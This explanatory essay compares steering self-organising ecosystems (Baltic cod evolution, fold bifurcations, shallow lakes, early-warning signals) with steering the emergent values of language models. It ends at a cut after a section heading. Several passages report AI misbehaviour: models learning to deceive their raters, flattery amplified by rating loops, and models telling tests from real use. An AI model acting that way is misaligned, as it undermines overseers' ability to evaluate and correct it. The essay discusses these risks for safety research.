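# Steering emergent values in learning systems: what ecosystem and fisheries management teaches

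## What does it mean to steer a system that organises itself?

In a self-organising system, overall order arises from interactions among the parts, with no part directing the whole. Fish stocks, lakes and grasslands are standard examples, and governments have tried to manage them for more than a century, with some successes and some famous collapses. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, resemble them in one respect that matters for safety. A developer picks the training data and procedure, but the model's values emerge from training without anyone writing them in. Some AI safety researchers have therefore asked whether ecosystem managers already know something about steering outcomes that nobody can set directly.

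### A fishery as the running example

The Eastern Baltic cod of the central Baltic Sea are an example of a system that organises itself. Each fish eats, grows, competes with its neighbours for food and spawns if it lives long enough. The manager sets only how much fishers may catch, with what gear and in which months. No official or fish decides how many cod there will be or how large they will get.

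The *state* of this system is its condition at a given moment: how many cod there are, and their ages, sizes and genes. A *driver* is an outside condition that changes slowly, such as the oxygen content of the deep water, or that a manager sets, such as fishing effort. In *System-level optimal yield* (2018), the fisheries scientist Jason Link defined an *emergent* property as one that appears unpredictably when simpler components combine into a larger whole. He added that even perfect knowledge of the components would not give perfect knowledge of the system.

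*Feedback* means that a change in the state comes back round to affect the state again. Balancing feedback shrinks the original change and amplifying feedback enlarges it. The simplest textbook model of a fish stock contains a balancing one:

B(t+1) = B(t) + r · B(t) · (1 − B(t)/K) − C

Here B is the total weight of the stock in a given year, r is its growth rate when fish are scarce, K is the largest stock the sea can support and C is the catch. Suppose K is 100,000 tonnes and r is 0.4. A crowded stock of 80,000 tonnes adds 6,400 tonnes a year, while a stock thinned to 50,000 tonnes adds 10,000, because the remaining fish have more to eat. The manager controls only one term in the formula, C.

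The formula leaves out evolution, which can also change a fished population. In the simulations of *Harvest‐induced evolution and effective population size*, fishing pushed a cod population below a fifth of what its waters could support. The survivors had less competition, grew faster and matured earlier, as the balancing feedback would predict. But the fishing also selectively removed large fish, and over the fishing period inherited changes reduced the length that fish would eventually reach by about 7 centimetres. When the simulated fishing stopped, the biomass recovered quickly, but the inherited traits had still not recovered when the runs ended.

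Han, Brennan and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic evidence for fisheries-induced evolution in Eastern Baltic cod*, estimated that the maximum length of a typical fish fell from 1,150 millimetres in 1996 to 539 in 2019. For much of the stock's recent history, fishing had killed cod at two to three times the rate that would give the largest sustainable catch. Gene variants associated with growth also shifted in a consistent direction, far more than randomly chosen variants did. The genetic evidence is limited, because the sample was 152 fish and no single variant passed the usual statistical threshold. Falling oxygen levels also damaged the stock over the same years. Still, the mechanism is easy to follow, and nobody had to intend the result. As GEOMAR, the German ocean research centre, explained in *“Shrinking” Cod* (2025), consistently removing the largest fish gives an advantage to those that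 mature small and early.

No one could have predicted the outcome from the fishing rules alone, either. *Interacting forces of predation and fishing affect species' maturation size* describes selection in the wild as a tug of war in which fishing pulls against predators, disease, competition and mate choice. One model of cod alone predicted a best size at maturity at least ten times smaller than the size biologists observed at the time. For pike in England's Lake Windermere, predation could cancel or even reverse the evolutionary effect of fishing.

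### A neural network in the same terms

Ecologists contrast self-organisation with imposed organisation, in which an outside authority designs a system for a purpose, as a farmer lays out a field. *Ecological Integrity of Hybrid Ecosystems in the Anthropocene* treats most present-day ecosystems as mixtures of both. A neural network is also a mixture, probably with more imposed organisation than the Baltic has.

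The network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. Large models have billions of them. During training an algorithm called gradient descent changes all the weights a little at a time:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · ∇L(w(t))

Here w is the full set of weights. L is the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on its examples, and ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Each weight moves slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, given the current values of all the other weights. This process repeats many times, and no weight contains a plan for the whole network. In fishery terms, the weights are the state, while the data, the rewards and the learning rate are drivers. The model's habits of behaviour are emergent.

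When a model trains on a fixed set of examples, the feedback is mostly balancing, because smaller errors generally produce smaller corrections and the weights settle down. That changes when a model learns from the consequences of its own outputs. Rewarding an answer makes the model more likely to give it again, which leads to more reward for the same answer.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei quotes Chris Olah, a fellow founder of Anthropic, as saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the learning algorithm, and the model's internal mechanisms emerge from these. Amodei concedes that those mechanisms are poorly understood.

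Training happens in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes in detail. In *pretraining*, a developer trains the network on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. A language model mostly learns to predict the next piece of text, and in doing so it picks up the manners and opinions of many writers.

*Fine-tuning* trains this model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards, such as a few thousand example answers in the tone the company wants.

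In *reinforcement learning*, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human ratings, or from an automatic check when a task has a right answer, as in mathematics.

During training, developers save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model. They can compare checkpoints and go back to one if something goes wrong, whereas fisheries managers have no saved copy of the 1996 cod stock to restore.

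*Continual learning* is learning that continues after release, so the system changes while it is in use. In a mild form that is already common, developers repeatedly collect user feedback, fine-tune the released model and release the updated version. A model that adjusted its own weights during each day's use would be a much stronger form.

### What a model's "values" are, and how researchers measure them

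Psychologists in the tradition of Shalom Schwartz define human values as goals that hold across situations and that people rank against each other. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) contrasts values with attitudes, which concern one particular object. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models, defining a model's values as the latent, stable preference structure behind its judgements in many contexts. In this report, a model's values are the tendencies in its choices that persist across situations. If a model prefers frank answers to flattering ones as a tutor, a coding assistant and a shop's help desk, and not just in a single conversation, frankness is one of its values. This definition doesn't imply that the model feels or wants anything.

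Researchers measure such dispositions mainly with test questions. People or another model, called a "judge", score free-text answers, while a computer can count answers picked from a list. Zhang and colleagues put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the results on the same ten value scales as the survey answers of about 95,000 people. Individual answers varied from one run to the next but clustered around a centre. Of 21 representative models, 11 showed less spread than any national group of humans.

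Another method is to have the model choose between pairs of outcomes, then calculate a score for each outcome from those choices. Mazeika and colleagues did this in 2025 with 23 models and 500 outcomes. They found that larger models chose more consistently, and argued that coherent value systems emerge with scale. Two later studies give reasons to be cautious about that conclusion.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) starts from the premise that a model which truly prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. The study built 100 ladders of seven statements, each slightly more desirable than the last, and compared every statement with 30 others from outside the ladder. A ladder passed a comparison if the model never chose a higher rung less often than a lower one. GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 percent of the comparisons when it answered at once and 58.6 percent when it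 could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1 and 74.3 percent, which counts against the idea that coherence comes with scale. Because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as failure, a low score may reflect noisy preferences more than absent ones. A judge model also helped to decide which ladders were sound, so the test depends partly on another model's judgement.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports a problem that matters more for steering. Five models made the same kinds of paired choice, first with no particular task and then while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across 1.2 million choices, the broad ranking of outcomes held up, but the finer trade-offs changed, such as how many lives in one region a model would exchange for one life in another. These exchange rates shifted by a median factor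 of 2.47. This is compatible with the stable centre in Zhang and colleagues' results, since an average over hundreds of scenarios can stay the same while each kind of work has its own centre. But a developer who tests a model in one setting learns rather little about its trade-offs in another.

Tests can also miss what a model conceals. Amodei compares testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking a suspected terrorist whether they are one. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Fisheries have a simpler measurement problem. Biologists usually age a fish by counting rings in its ear stones, but the rings are unreliable in Eastern Baltic cod. Assessors therefore had poor age data for a collapsing stock until researchers developed a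 way to determine age from the stones' chemistry.

### Push the state, change a driver, or change the feedbacks

A manager can *push the state* directly. In a murky lake, a manager might remove the small fish that eat water fleas, so that the fleas multiply and eat more of the algae. Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they found a model's internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it. The resulting "Golden Gate Claude" brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Loading an old checkpoint is a blunter push, because it resets every weight. A push leaves the drivers and feedbacks unchanged, so they may carry the system back to where it was before.

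To *change a driver* is to alter the conditions and let the system respond. A lake manager, for example, cuts the fertiliser running off nearby fields. The authorities in the Baltic banned targeted fishing of Eastern Baltic cod in 2019, and GEOMAR's 2025 measurements still showed no rebound in body size. For a model, the drivers include the mix of training data and what gets rewarded. A written instruction at the start of a conversation is a weak and temporary driver because it doesn't change the weights. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the measure that takes the least effort and still works for each value: an instruction for values that shift easily, and further training for those that don't.

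The remaining option is to *change the feedbacks*. Suppose the catch from the imaginary stock above is fixed at 10,000 tonnes a year. That is a fifth of a stock of 50,000 tonnes but half of a stock of 20,000, so the fewer fish there are, the larger the share the fishery takes. A rule that lowers the catch whenever surveys find fewer fish reverses this loop. A chatbot can have the same problem. If users rate flattering answers more highly and the company trains each new version on those ratings, flattery grows with each version. The company could measure flattery before each update and give the ratings less weight whenever it rises, which would turn an amplifying loop into a balancing one.

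The system adapts to whichever option the manager takes. *Fisheries management as a Stackelberg Evolutionary Game* treats this as a game in which the manager moves first by setting the harvest, and the fish respond by evolving. Northeast Arctic cod matured at 10 to 11 years in the 1930s, but at about 7 by the 1990s. A sensible manager takes that response into account when setting the harvest.

### Complex systems and AI safety

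Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside drew the comparison with AI at length in 2022. They argued that neural networks have the hallmarks of complex systems: functions spread over many parts, feedback loops, abilities that nobody planned, and internal content that organises itself once a developer has chosen a loss to minimise. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley who had Hendrycks as a doctoral student in his group, took up the theme in 2023. He argued that the usual engineering remedies, such as adding backups or splitting a machine into separate modules, do not suit a system whose parts keep adjusting to one another. The case rested on analogy, not new experiments, and Steinhardt granted that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet common in neural networks. Critics have questioned the analogy itself, but the practical proposals are still worth considering.

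One way to steer a self-organising system is to avoid gradual incentives towards bad behaviour. A low dose of antibiotic spares slightly resistant bacteria, so each small step towards resistance helps bacteria survive. Steinhardt worried that training could work the same way. If a model's human raters are error-prone at first and improve gradually, the model may learn to deceive them early on and get better at it as they improve. If oversight is strict from the start, successful deception would require a large change in the model's behaviour, which training might never find. The Baltic cod show how effective gradual incentives can be, since maturing at a slightly smaller size could bring a slight advantage at every step. However, strict oversight is difficult to provide once a model is more capable than the people checking it.

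Steinhardt also wanted models to be diverse. Companies deploy many copies of one model, or many models fine-tuned from the same base, and these may all share a fault. Models that differ could act as checks on each other. But Steinhardt acknowledged that models with different goals may compete, and that competition could favour worse behaviour across the population.

The advice to avoid positive (amplifying) feedback loops applied above all when a model's abilities help it gain further abilities or when its goals shift quickly.

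The last proposal, that *large safe systems grow out of small safe ones*, comes from John Gall's 1975 book on how systems fail. Steinhardt concluded from it that if a model comes out of pretraining with bad goals, developers should not expect fine-tuning to repair them. Steinhardt's advice was to build in good behaviour during pretraining, including a readiness to accept shutdown, and to leave the use of outside tools until later. Hendrycks and Woodside also took from Gall the maxim that a large system made by enlarging a small one does not behave like the small one. Both maxims can be true, but if they are, a developer who starts with a safe small model has to test it again at every size.

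## Why do ecosystems shift abruptly, and why is it hard to go back?

Many systems respond gradually when a manager changes a driver gradually. But some fish stocks and lakes held roughly steady through decades of growing pressure, changed within a few years, and stayed changed after the pressure eased. Ecologists call a large, lasting change in how a system behaves a *regime shift*. Most of them use a theory that took shape in the 1970s to explain why these shifts can be so abrupt.

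### Resilience is different from stability

*Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) distinguishes stability from resilience. Stability is a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable if it returns faster and with smaller swings. Resilience is the ability to absorb disturbance while keeping the same relationships among the system's parts.

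A system can persist even when its populations are unstable. The spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada, is usually very rare, but it had broken out six times between the early 1700s and the time Holling wrote. Each outbreak kills much of the mature balsam fir and makes room for spruce and birch, which the fir would otherwise crowd out. The large swings in budworm numbers therefore help the mixture of species persist.

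Holling pictured a system as having one or more *domains of attraction*. A domain is a set of conditions from which the system settles into the same pattern, as a ball released anywhere in a valley rolls to the same bottom. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) measured resilience by the size of the valley, meaning the largest disturbance a state can take without tipping into another.

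From 1898 to 1940, Lake Michigan's trout catch fluctuated around six million pounds a year. It then rose for four years, but by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct. The collapse was apparently triggered by the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the Great Lakes after the Welland Canal was built. Yet lampreys were still scarce when the trout population collapsed. Holling argued that decades of heavy fishing had already used up the stock's resilience, so some other surprise would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not come.

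The mathematics came largely from the study of predators. Noy-Meir (1975) treated grazing as predation, with livestock as the predator and plants as the prey. May (1977) applied similar reasoning to pastures, insect pests and parasites, and Walker and Meyers (2004) place that paper beside Holling's paper at the start of the field.

### A stock that collapses

A model of this family appears in Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*:

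dx/dt = r · x · (1 − x/K) − c · x²/(x² + 1)

Here x is the biomass of the stock and dx/dt is how fast it changes. The first term is logistic growth, with r = 1 and K = 10, and the second is the harvest. The driver is the harvest pressure c, the most that fishers can remove per unit of time when fish are plentiful.

The harvest term produces the amplifying feedback. As with the fixed catch described earlier, the fishers take a larger share of the stock as it shrinks: 0.12c at a biomass of 8, 0.40c at 2 and 0.50c at 1. Below 1 the share falls again because the last few fish are hard to find, which keeps the stock from disappearing.

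The stock rests wherever growth equals harvest. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

c = (1 − x/10) · (x + 1/x)

For any biomass, this formula gives the pressure that would hold the stock there. Some pressures correspond to one resting point and others to three:

| Harvest pressure c | High stable state | Unstable boundary | Low stable state | Largest sudden loss the high state survives |
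|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.9 | none | none | any loss short of total |
| 1.8 | 7.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 83% |
| 2.0 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 0.68 | 73% |
| 2.5 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.46 | 37% |
| 2.6 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.44 | 9% |
| 2.7 | none | none | 0.42 | no high state left |

The unstable boundary is the hilltop between two valleys. At c = 2.6, a stock of 4.8 grows slightly faster than fishers remove it and climbs back to 5.0, but a stock of 4.4 grows slightly slower than they remove it and shrinks to 0.44.

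Suppose c starts at 1 and rises slowly. Biomass declines smoothly from 8.9 to about 4.8. At c ≈ 2.604, the high state and the unstable boundary meet and disappear. This is the *tipping point*, or *fold bifurcation*. It is called a fold because, on a graph of biomass against pressure, the curve of resting points runs down to the right, folds back to the left, and then turns right again near the bottom. With no nearby resting point left, the stock falls to about 0.44.

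Now the managers lower c. At c = 2.5, the stock stays at 0.46, although it was stable at 5.8 under the same pressure before the collapse. At c = 2.0, it has risen only to 0.68. The low state disappears only when c falls below about 1.79, with the biomass at about 1.1, and the stock then climbs to about 7.7. A tiny increase in fishing pressure caused the collapse, but undoing it requires a 31 percent cut from the pressure at which the stock collapsed. This dependence on history is called *hysteresis*.

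Biomass is a poor guide to danger in this model. Between c = 2.0 and c = 2.6 it drops by about a third, which many fisheries would tolerate. Over the same range, the largest sudden loss that the stock can survive drops from 73 percent to 9 percent. Scheffer and colleagues make the same point about folded systems in general: anyone monitoring one before the switch sees little change. (Dakos and colleagues built their simulations to find out whether finer statistics could give a warning.)

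### Four changes that people confuse

A sharp drop on a chart can come from a fold, but also from several other things, and they call for different remedies.

The drop may be a *steep but reversible response*. Take the same model and halve K to 5. Raising c from 1.45 to 1.60, an increase of about a tenth, now cuts the biomass from 2.5 to 1.0. That looks like a collapse, but every pressure has only one resting point, and lowering c to 1.45 brings the stock back to 2.5. The fold exists only when K is larger than about 5.2. Scheffer and colleagues give a similar condition for a minimal model of an unwanted property such as murkiness:

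dx/dt = a − b·x + r·f(x)

Here a is the outside input, b is the rate at which the murkiness clears, and r·f(x) is the amplifying feedback. Two stable states are possible only if the steepest slope of the feedback term is greater than b. Amplifying feedback is therefore necessary for two stable states in this model, but not sufficient.

An ecosystem has *alternative stable states* when two states can each persist under the same outside conditions. In the original model, this happens when the pressure, c, is between 1.79 and 2.60. At a pressure of 2.0, for example, one stock can persist at 7.3 and another at 0.68, and a surveyor would need to know their histories to explain the difference.

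A *jump caused by a large shock* can happen without any change in the driver. At c = 2.0, a disease that kills 70 percent of the fish leaves a stock of 2.2, which recovers. A disease that kills 75 percent leaves 1.8, which is below the boundary, and the stock sinks to 0.68. If there were only one stable state, the stock would recover from both. So a big crash after a storm or an epidemic isn't by itself evidence of a tipping point. Someone has to wait and see whether the system recovers.

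Finally, a regime shift may be *slow enough to go unnoticed for years*. If c rises slowly to 2.62 and stays there, the high state no longer exists, but growth and harvest still almost balance around its old position. The stock takes about 44 units of time to fall from 5 to 4 (years, if r is an annual rate), and then about 12 to fall from 4 to 1. For most of that period it would look like a stable, slightly depleted fishery. The delay gives managers a chance to reverse the decline. If they cut c to 2.5 while the biomass is still above 3.7, the stock recovers to 5.8, but the same cut a few years later leaves it at 0.46.

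### What counts as evidence

Ecologists argue about evidence partly because they use "alternative stable states" in two senses. Beisner and colleagues (2003) describe a community perspective, in which ecologists hold the environment fixed and ask how many stable configurations the species can form. They also describe an ecosystem perspective, which they trace to May, in which ecologists ask what happens to a system as its environment changes. Experimenters in the community tradition change the system's state and leave the drivers alone, while those in the ecosystem tradition raise and lower a driver.

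An experiment that pushes an ecosystem's state demonstrates a second stable state only if the new state remains stable after the experimenter stops intervening, according to Beisner and colleagues. A pond that stays clear only while somebody keeps removing fish has not moved to a second stable state.

Observation alone is weaker evidence. Scheffer and colleagues warned that a large shift proves little, since a steep but reversible response would look the same, and that statistical methods are poor at inferring the underlying system from noisy records. Finding an amplifying feedback doesn't settle the matter either. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy* (Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues, 2022) cites several works that made this point, including a 2005 review of experiments by Schröder and colleagues. The most convincing cases combine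 repeated shifts, a known feedback that maintains each state, and a model showing that the feedback is strong enough to explain the data. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) also concluded that field observations provide hints, but a good diagnosis needs experiments and models.

### Shallow lakes

Shallow lakes are the best-known field case, and one of the few in which researchers have both changed a driver and changed the ecosystem's state directly. In their original condition, these lakes usually have clear water and beds of underwater plants. Fertiliser and sewage add nutrients, often for years, with hardly any visible effect. Then, when nutrients reach a certain level, the water turns murky with algae and most of the plants disappear.

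A lake's clear and murky conditions each maintain themselves. Plants take nutrients out of the water, hold down the mud and shelter the water fleas that eat algae. This clears the water, and clear water helps the plants grow. In a lake without plants, fish eat the exposed water fleas and stir up mud as they search the bottom for food. So over a middle range of nutrient levels, the same lake could be either clear or murky.

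In Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, phosphorus rose and later fell. Stoneworts, large algae that grow in beds like plants, covered part of the lake until rising phosphorus was followed by their disappearance in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Managers then gradually reduced the nutrients flowing in. The stoneworts came back in the 1990s, at phosphorus concentrations substantially below those at which they had vanished, as the fold model predicts. This comparison uses the phosphorus concentration in the water, not the amount flowing in, so slow release from the sediment can't by itself explain the gap. Slow recolonisation might explain some of it, so the record from this one lake is consistent with hysteresis but doesn't prove it.

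Fish removal comes closer to a proper test. Managers take out most of the fish once, leaving the nutrients much as they were. Scheffer and colleagues reported that this "shock therapy" could make a murky lake permanently clear if the nutrient level was not too high. If so, the same nutrient level supports both states, as the theory requires.

"Permanent" was a strong word for the results of a study that covered five years in four small lakes in the Netherlands and Denmark. Looking back two decades later, Norberg and colleagues describe clearer water in the short to medium term but less positive results in the long term. They give several reasons: algae that water fleas cannot easily eat became more common, the young of the predatory fish that were meant to help ate water fleas, and the sediment released its stored nutrients back into the water. A five-year study can't show whether a lake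 that later clouds over had a stable clear state that vanished as nutrients built up, or had only one stable state and was slowly returning to it.

Shocks also work in the other direction. A hurricane in 1947 destroyed the underwater plants of Lake Apopka in Florida and probably triggered the collapse of its water quality. Changes in the surrounding farmland had already made the lake more vulnerable. Deeper lakes, however, may respond to nutrients smoothly, without a fold.

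### Fish, grass and coral

Holling's Great Lakes cases include some of the clearest examples of populations failing to recover. Before 1930, fishers heavily exploited lake herring in Lake Erie and whitefish in Lake Huron. Both populations dropped suddenly after a long run of high catches, and neither showed any sign of recovery when fishing eased. The herring declined in the early 1920s, before the major deterioration in water quality, although worsening water might have kept both populations low afterward.

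At Windermere, a trapping programme that began in 1939 drastically reduced the perch population within three years. Nobody removed perch from the lake's North Basin after 1947, but when Holling wrote, the population there had still shown no tendency to return to its old level. This approximates the persistence test well, although other conditions could also have changed in an open lake over a quarter of a century.

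A 17-year experiment varied how heavily cattle grazed on dry rangelands in the western United States. Once trees and shrubs had become dense enough to use up most of the moisture, removing the cattle did not bring back the grass. Ranchers who wanted grass would have to remove the trees.

Holling admitted that such examples were a biased sample, and that some badly disturbed systems had recovered fully. Most of those were open systems, where species could return from elsewhere. Several lakes also improved after towns diverted their sewage, but slowly, because nutrients had accumulated in the sediment.

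Caribbean coral reefs are close to a natural experiment on resilience. A hurricane badly damaged reefs in 1981, and algae began to invade the bare patches. Sea urchins ate the algae, and the coral recolonised. In the following years, a disease killed most of the urchins. Fishing had already removed many of the fish that also ate algae, so nothing was left to stop fleshy algae from overgrowing the reefs. The reefs had stayed resilient after losing one kind of grazer, but lost that resilience when the urchins died too. Scheffer and colleagues knew of no event that would shift such a reef back.

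### How common are thresholds?

Somebody picked each of these cases because something dramatic had happened. Walker and Meyers started a database of thresholds in 2004 because the field lacked readily available data, but a collection of positive cases cannot show how often thresholds occur.

Hillebrand and colleagues (2020) looked for thresholds in a different way. They gathered 36 meta-analyses, each pooling many studies of one kind of pressure, such as warming, fertiliser or fishing. Together these held 4,601 measured effects. If thresholds are common, stronger pressures should push more systems past them, and this should leave statistical traces.

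The study applied three tests for thresholds to 36 datasets. In 23 of them, responses changed with the strength of the pressure, but a gradual relationship would also produce this result. The spread of responses changed significantly in only eight, and on closer inspection just three were consistent with a new kind of response emerging above a threshold. These three concerned the effects of land use on mammals, warming on corals, and fertiliser on microbial respiration. None of the 36 datasets showed responses clustering into two groups, as alternative stable states would suggest.

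This is weaker evidence against thresholds than it may seem. When Hillebrand and colleagues ran their tests on artificial data with built-in thresholds, the tests worked well on ideal data, but the clustering test lost all its power at moderate noise. Systems also differ in where their thresholds lie, so pooling them makes many abrupt shifts look like one gradual change. This could easily happen, since in the harvest model a change in K alone decides whether the stock has a fold.

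Lade and colleagues (2021) objected mainly that failing to find thresholds in pooled data does not invalidate the experiments and observations on particular ecosystems. They added that a threshold may move over time, or may operate on a longer timescale than the observations cover. Hillebrand and colleagues (2021) agreed that thresholds exist and are hard to detect. But they replied that journals are unlikely to publish a case study that finds no threshold, so nobody knows whether thresholds exist in many more ecosystems or only in the published cases.

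Norberg and colleagues, a group that included Hillebrand and researchers from the Stockholm Resilience Centre, then expressed the disagreement as a fraction. Supporters of a theory tend to count the cases that fit it, n. Judging how general the theory is requires n/N, where N is the number of all relevant cases, including the dull ones. For alternative stable states, n is clearly above zero, but N is mostly unknown. Even for shallow lakes, ecologists still dispute whether alternative states explain the long-term records of algae.

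The introduction to a 2021 *Special feature* on long-term ecological datasets contrasted the meta-analyses with records from layered sediments. These records cover far longer periods than most experiments and contain multiple reorganisations of whole ecosystems in response to outside change. They support the existence of regime shifts, but a reorganisation in the sediment record doesn't necessarily mean that two states were stable under the same conditions.

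Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions*, point to a weakness in the simple models. The harvest equation treats the stock as one well-mixed mass. Dryland plants, however, grow in patches, which can rearrange when water runs short in ways that delay or even prevent collapse. An averaged model with a fold may therefore predict a collapse that the real landscape avoids. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (June 2026) still presents collapsing fisheries, murky lakes and spreading deserts as shifts that may be difficult or impossible to reverse in the time managers have.

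The evidence seems good enough to treat hysteresis as a real risk in systems with a strong, known amplifying feedback. But complexity alone does not justify assuming that a system has a fold, and the evidence rarely lets anyone predict where a fold lies.

Researchers also disagree about how managers should deal with an uncertain threshold. Scheffer and colleagues advised them to focus less on preventing shocks, which are hard to predict, and more on the slow variables that set resilience, such as nutrient stocks and land use. Lade and colleagues argue that knowing a threshold may exist makes people more careful, and they cite behavioural experiments in which resource users held back to avoid one. Hillebrand and colleagues object that participants in such experiments already know the threshold exists. In real fisheries, they say, catch limits regularly exceed the scientific recommendation,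 and where scientists give a range, officials choose from its upper end. In the harvest model, a fishery that treats 2.60 as its target is still on the safe side of the fold, but an unexpected loss of a tenth of the fish would collapse it.

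## Can an abrupt shift be seen coming?

In the harvest model, biomass gives little warning of the collapse, but the speed at which the stock recovers from small disturbances changes more noticeably. Ecologists have spent about two decades trying to use that change as a warning signal. They have succeeded in experimental lakes, with daily measurements and a neighboring undisturbed lake for comparison. On ordinary monitoring records, the same kind of signal has often done little better than chance.

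### Why recovery slows near a fold

Suppose a storm kills a few fish. Let x* be the biomass at which the stock rests, y the small distance from it after the storm, and f(x) growth minus harvest. f is zero at x*, and any smooth curve looks straight from close up, so the distance changes at a rate nearly proportional to itself:

dy/dt ≈ λ · y, where λ is the slope of f at x*

At a stable resting point λ is negative, and the distance shrinks as

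y(t) = y(0) · e^(−|λ|t)

The return time is 1/|λ|. After that long, 37 percent of the disturbance is left. For the harvest model the slope works out as

λ = 1 − x*/5 − 2c·x* / (x*² + 1)²

At c = 1 this gives −0.78 and a return time of about 1.3 years. At c = 2.5 it gives −0.19 and 5.2 years.

The return time grows without limit as the stock nears the fold, an effect called *critical slowing down*. Between the high resting point and the unstable boundary, growth exceeds harvest, so the graph of f forms a low hump that touches zero at both ends. Rising pressure moves the two ends together and flattens the hump. When the ends meet, the slope there is zero and nothing pulls the stock back.

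Nobody gets to watch a clean recovery in a real sea, because the next disturbance arrives before the last one has faded. The usual way to represent this is to add random pushes of typical size σ:

dy = −|λ| · y · dt + σ · dW

When two surveys are a time Δt apart, a share e^(−|λ|Δt) of the first deviation remains at the second survey, and the rest of the second deviation is new noise. That share is the *autocorrelation*, the correlation between one measurement and the next. Recovery reduces the stock's variance V by 2|λ|V per unit of time and noise adds σ², so V settles at σ²/(2|λ|). Both statistics rise as |λ| shrinks, and an observer can calculate them without knowing the equation for the stock.

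| Harvest pressure c | Return time | Autocorrelation, samples one unit apart | Variance, relative to c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 | 5.2 | 0.83 | 4.1 |
| 2.6 | 26 | 0.96 | 20 |

Most of the rise in variance comes close to the fold, so the warning is late. Going from c = 1 to c = 2 covers about 60 percent of the distance to the fold but raises the variance by less than two thirds. Going from 2.5 to 2.6 raises it fivefold. By then the formulas are also less reliable, because the boundary is only 0.4 below the resting point and ordinary noise may carry the stock across it.

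Either statistic can also rise for reasons unrelated to an approaching shift. Stormier weather increases σ, and therefore the variance, even if the stock recovers as fast as before. Autocorrelation doesn't depend on σ, but it rises if disturbances start to last longer, as in a run of warm years. Analysts therefore prefer to see both statistics rise together, which makes a false alarm less likely.

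In practice, an analyst removes the trend and seasonal cycle from a record, calculates the statistics in a sliding window, and checks whether they rise. The level of autocorrelation depends on how far apart the samples are. At c = 2.5, it is 0.83 for yearly surveys but only 0.38 for surveys every five years. Batt, Eason and Garmestani (2019), in *Time scale of resilience loss*, tested whether the upward trend also depends on spacing. They resampled data from a simulated lake and a real one at a range of time scales, and autocorrelation rose in much the same way at all of them. This helps lake managers, whose sensors differ widely in how often they take readings.

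Strong noise can produce another warning sign, *flickering*, in which the system jumps back and forth between its two states before settling in the new one. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* cites a study of lake sediments by Wang and colleagues, who found traces of flickering between clear and murky water years before the lake turned murky for good.

### Adding predators to Peter Lake

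In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) deliberately caused a regime shift in a lake and looked for warning signals. They used Peter Lake and Paul Lake, in the Upper Peninsula of Michigan, which were two basins of one lake until an earthen dike separated them. Paul's water flows into Peter, so researchers can disturb Peter without affecting Paul, which gets the same weather and serves as a reference.

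Early in 2008, Peter Lake had about 39 adult largemouth bass and many small fish, which eat zooplankton. Paul Lake had at least 200 adult bass and few small fish. The team expected extra bass to eat the small fish or scare them into the shallows, so larger water fleas could graze on the algae. They first added 1,200 golden shiners to Peter Lake to make the small fish even more dominant. Then they added 12 bass in July 2008 and another 30 in June and July 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake had nearly 1,300 young bass. By mid-August 2010, Peter Lake resembled Paul Lake in its small fish, zooplankton and algae.

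Each summer the team measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, from daily water samples and with floating sensors that took readings every five minutes. They calculated each day's main indicators from the previous 28 days only, using just the data a manager would have had at the time. In Peter Lake the return rate was close to zero for most of July 2009, and again in 2010 until late July, meaning that chlorophyll barely recovered from one day to the next. Variance was high for most of 2009 and early 2010. Paul Lake showed no such pattern. A test for nonlinear behaviour, which can expose some common kinds of false signal, was positive for Peter Lake (p = 0.011) but not for Paul Lake (p = 0.184).

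These signals appeared more than a year before the transition to the new food web was complete. Encouragingly, they showed up in the algae, several links down the food chain from the bass. But the food web was already reorganising when the indicators rose, and nobody tried to stop it, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the warning came in time.

Carpenter and colleagues also made detection as easy as they could by pushing the lake slowly, sampling it often and comparing it with a twin lake. Carpenter conceded in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that such intense and continuous monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem. Spears (2017) raised the more basic objection that lake indicators of this kind assume a particular form of regime shift, and that ecologists may trust this assumption more than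 the evidence allows. Carpenter and colleagues did not know the exact mechanism of their transition, and took the result as a sign that the indicators work without that knowledge. This is a fair reading for the one lake they tested.

### Turning off the nutrients

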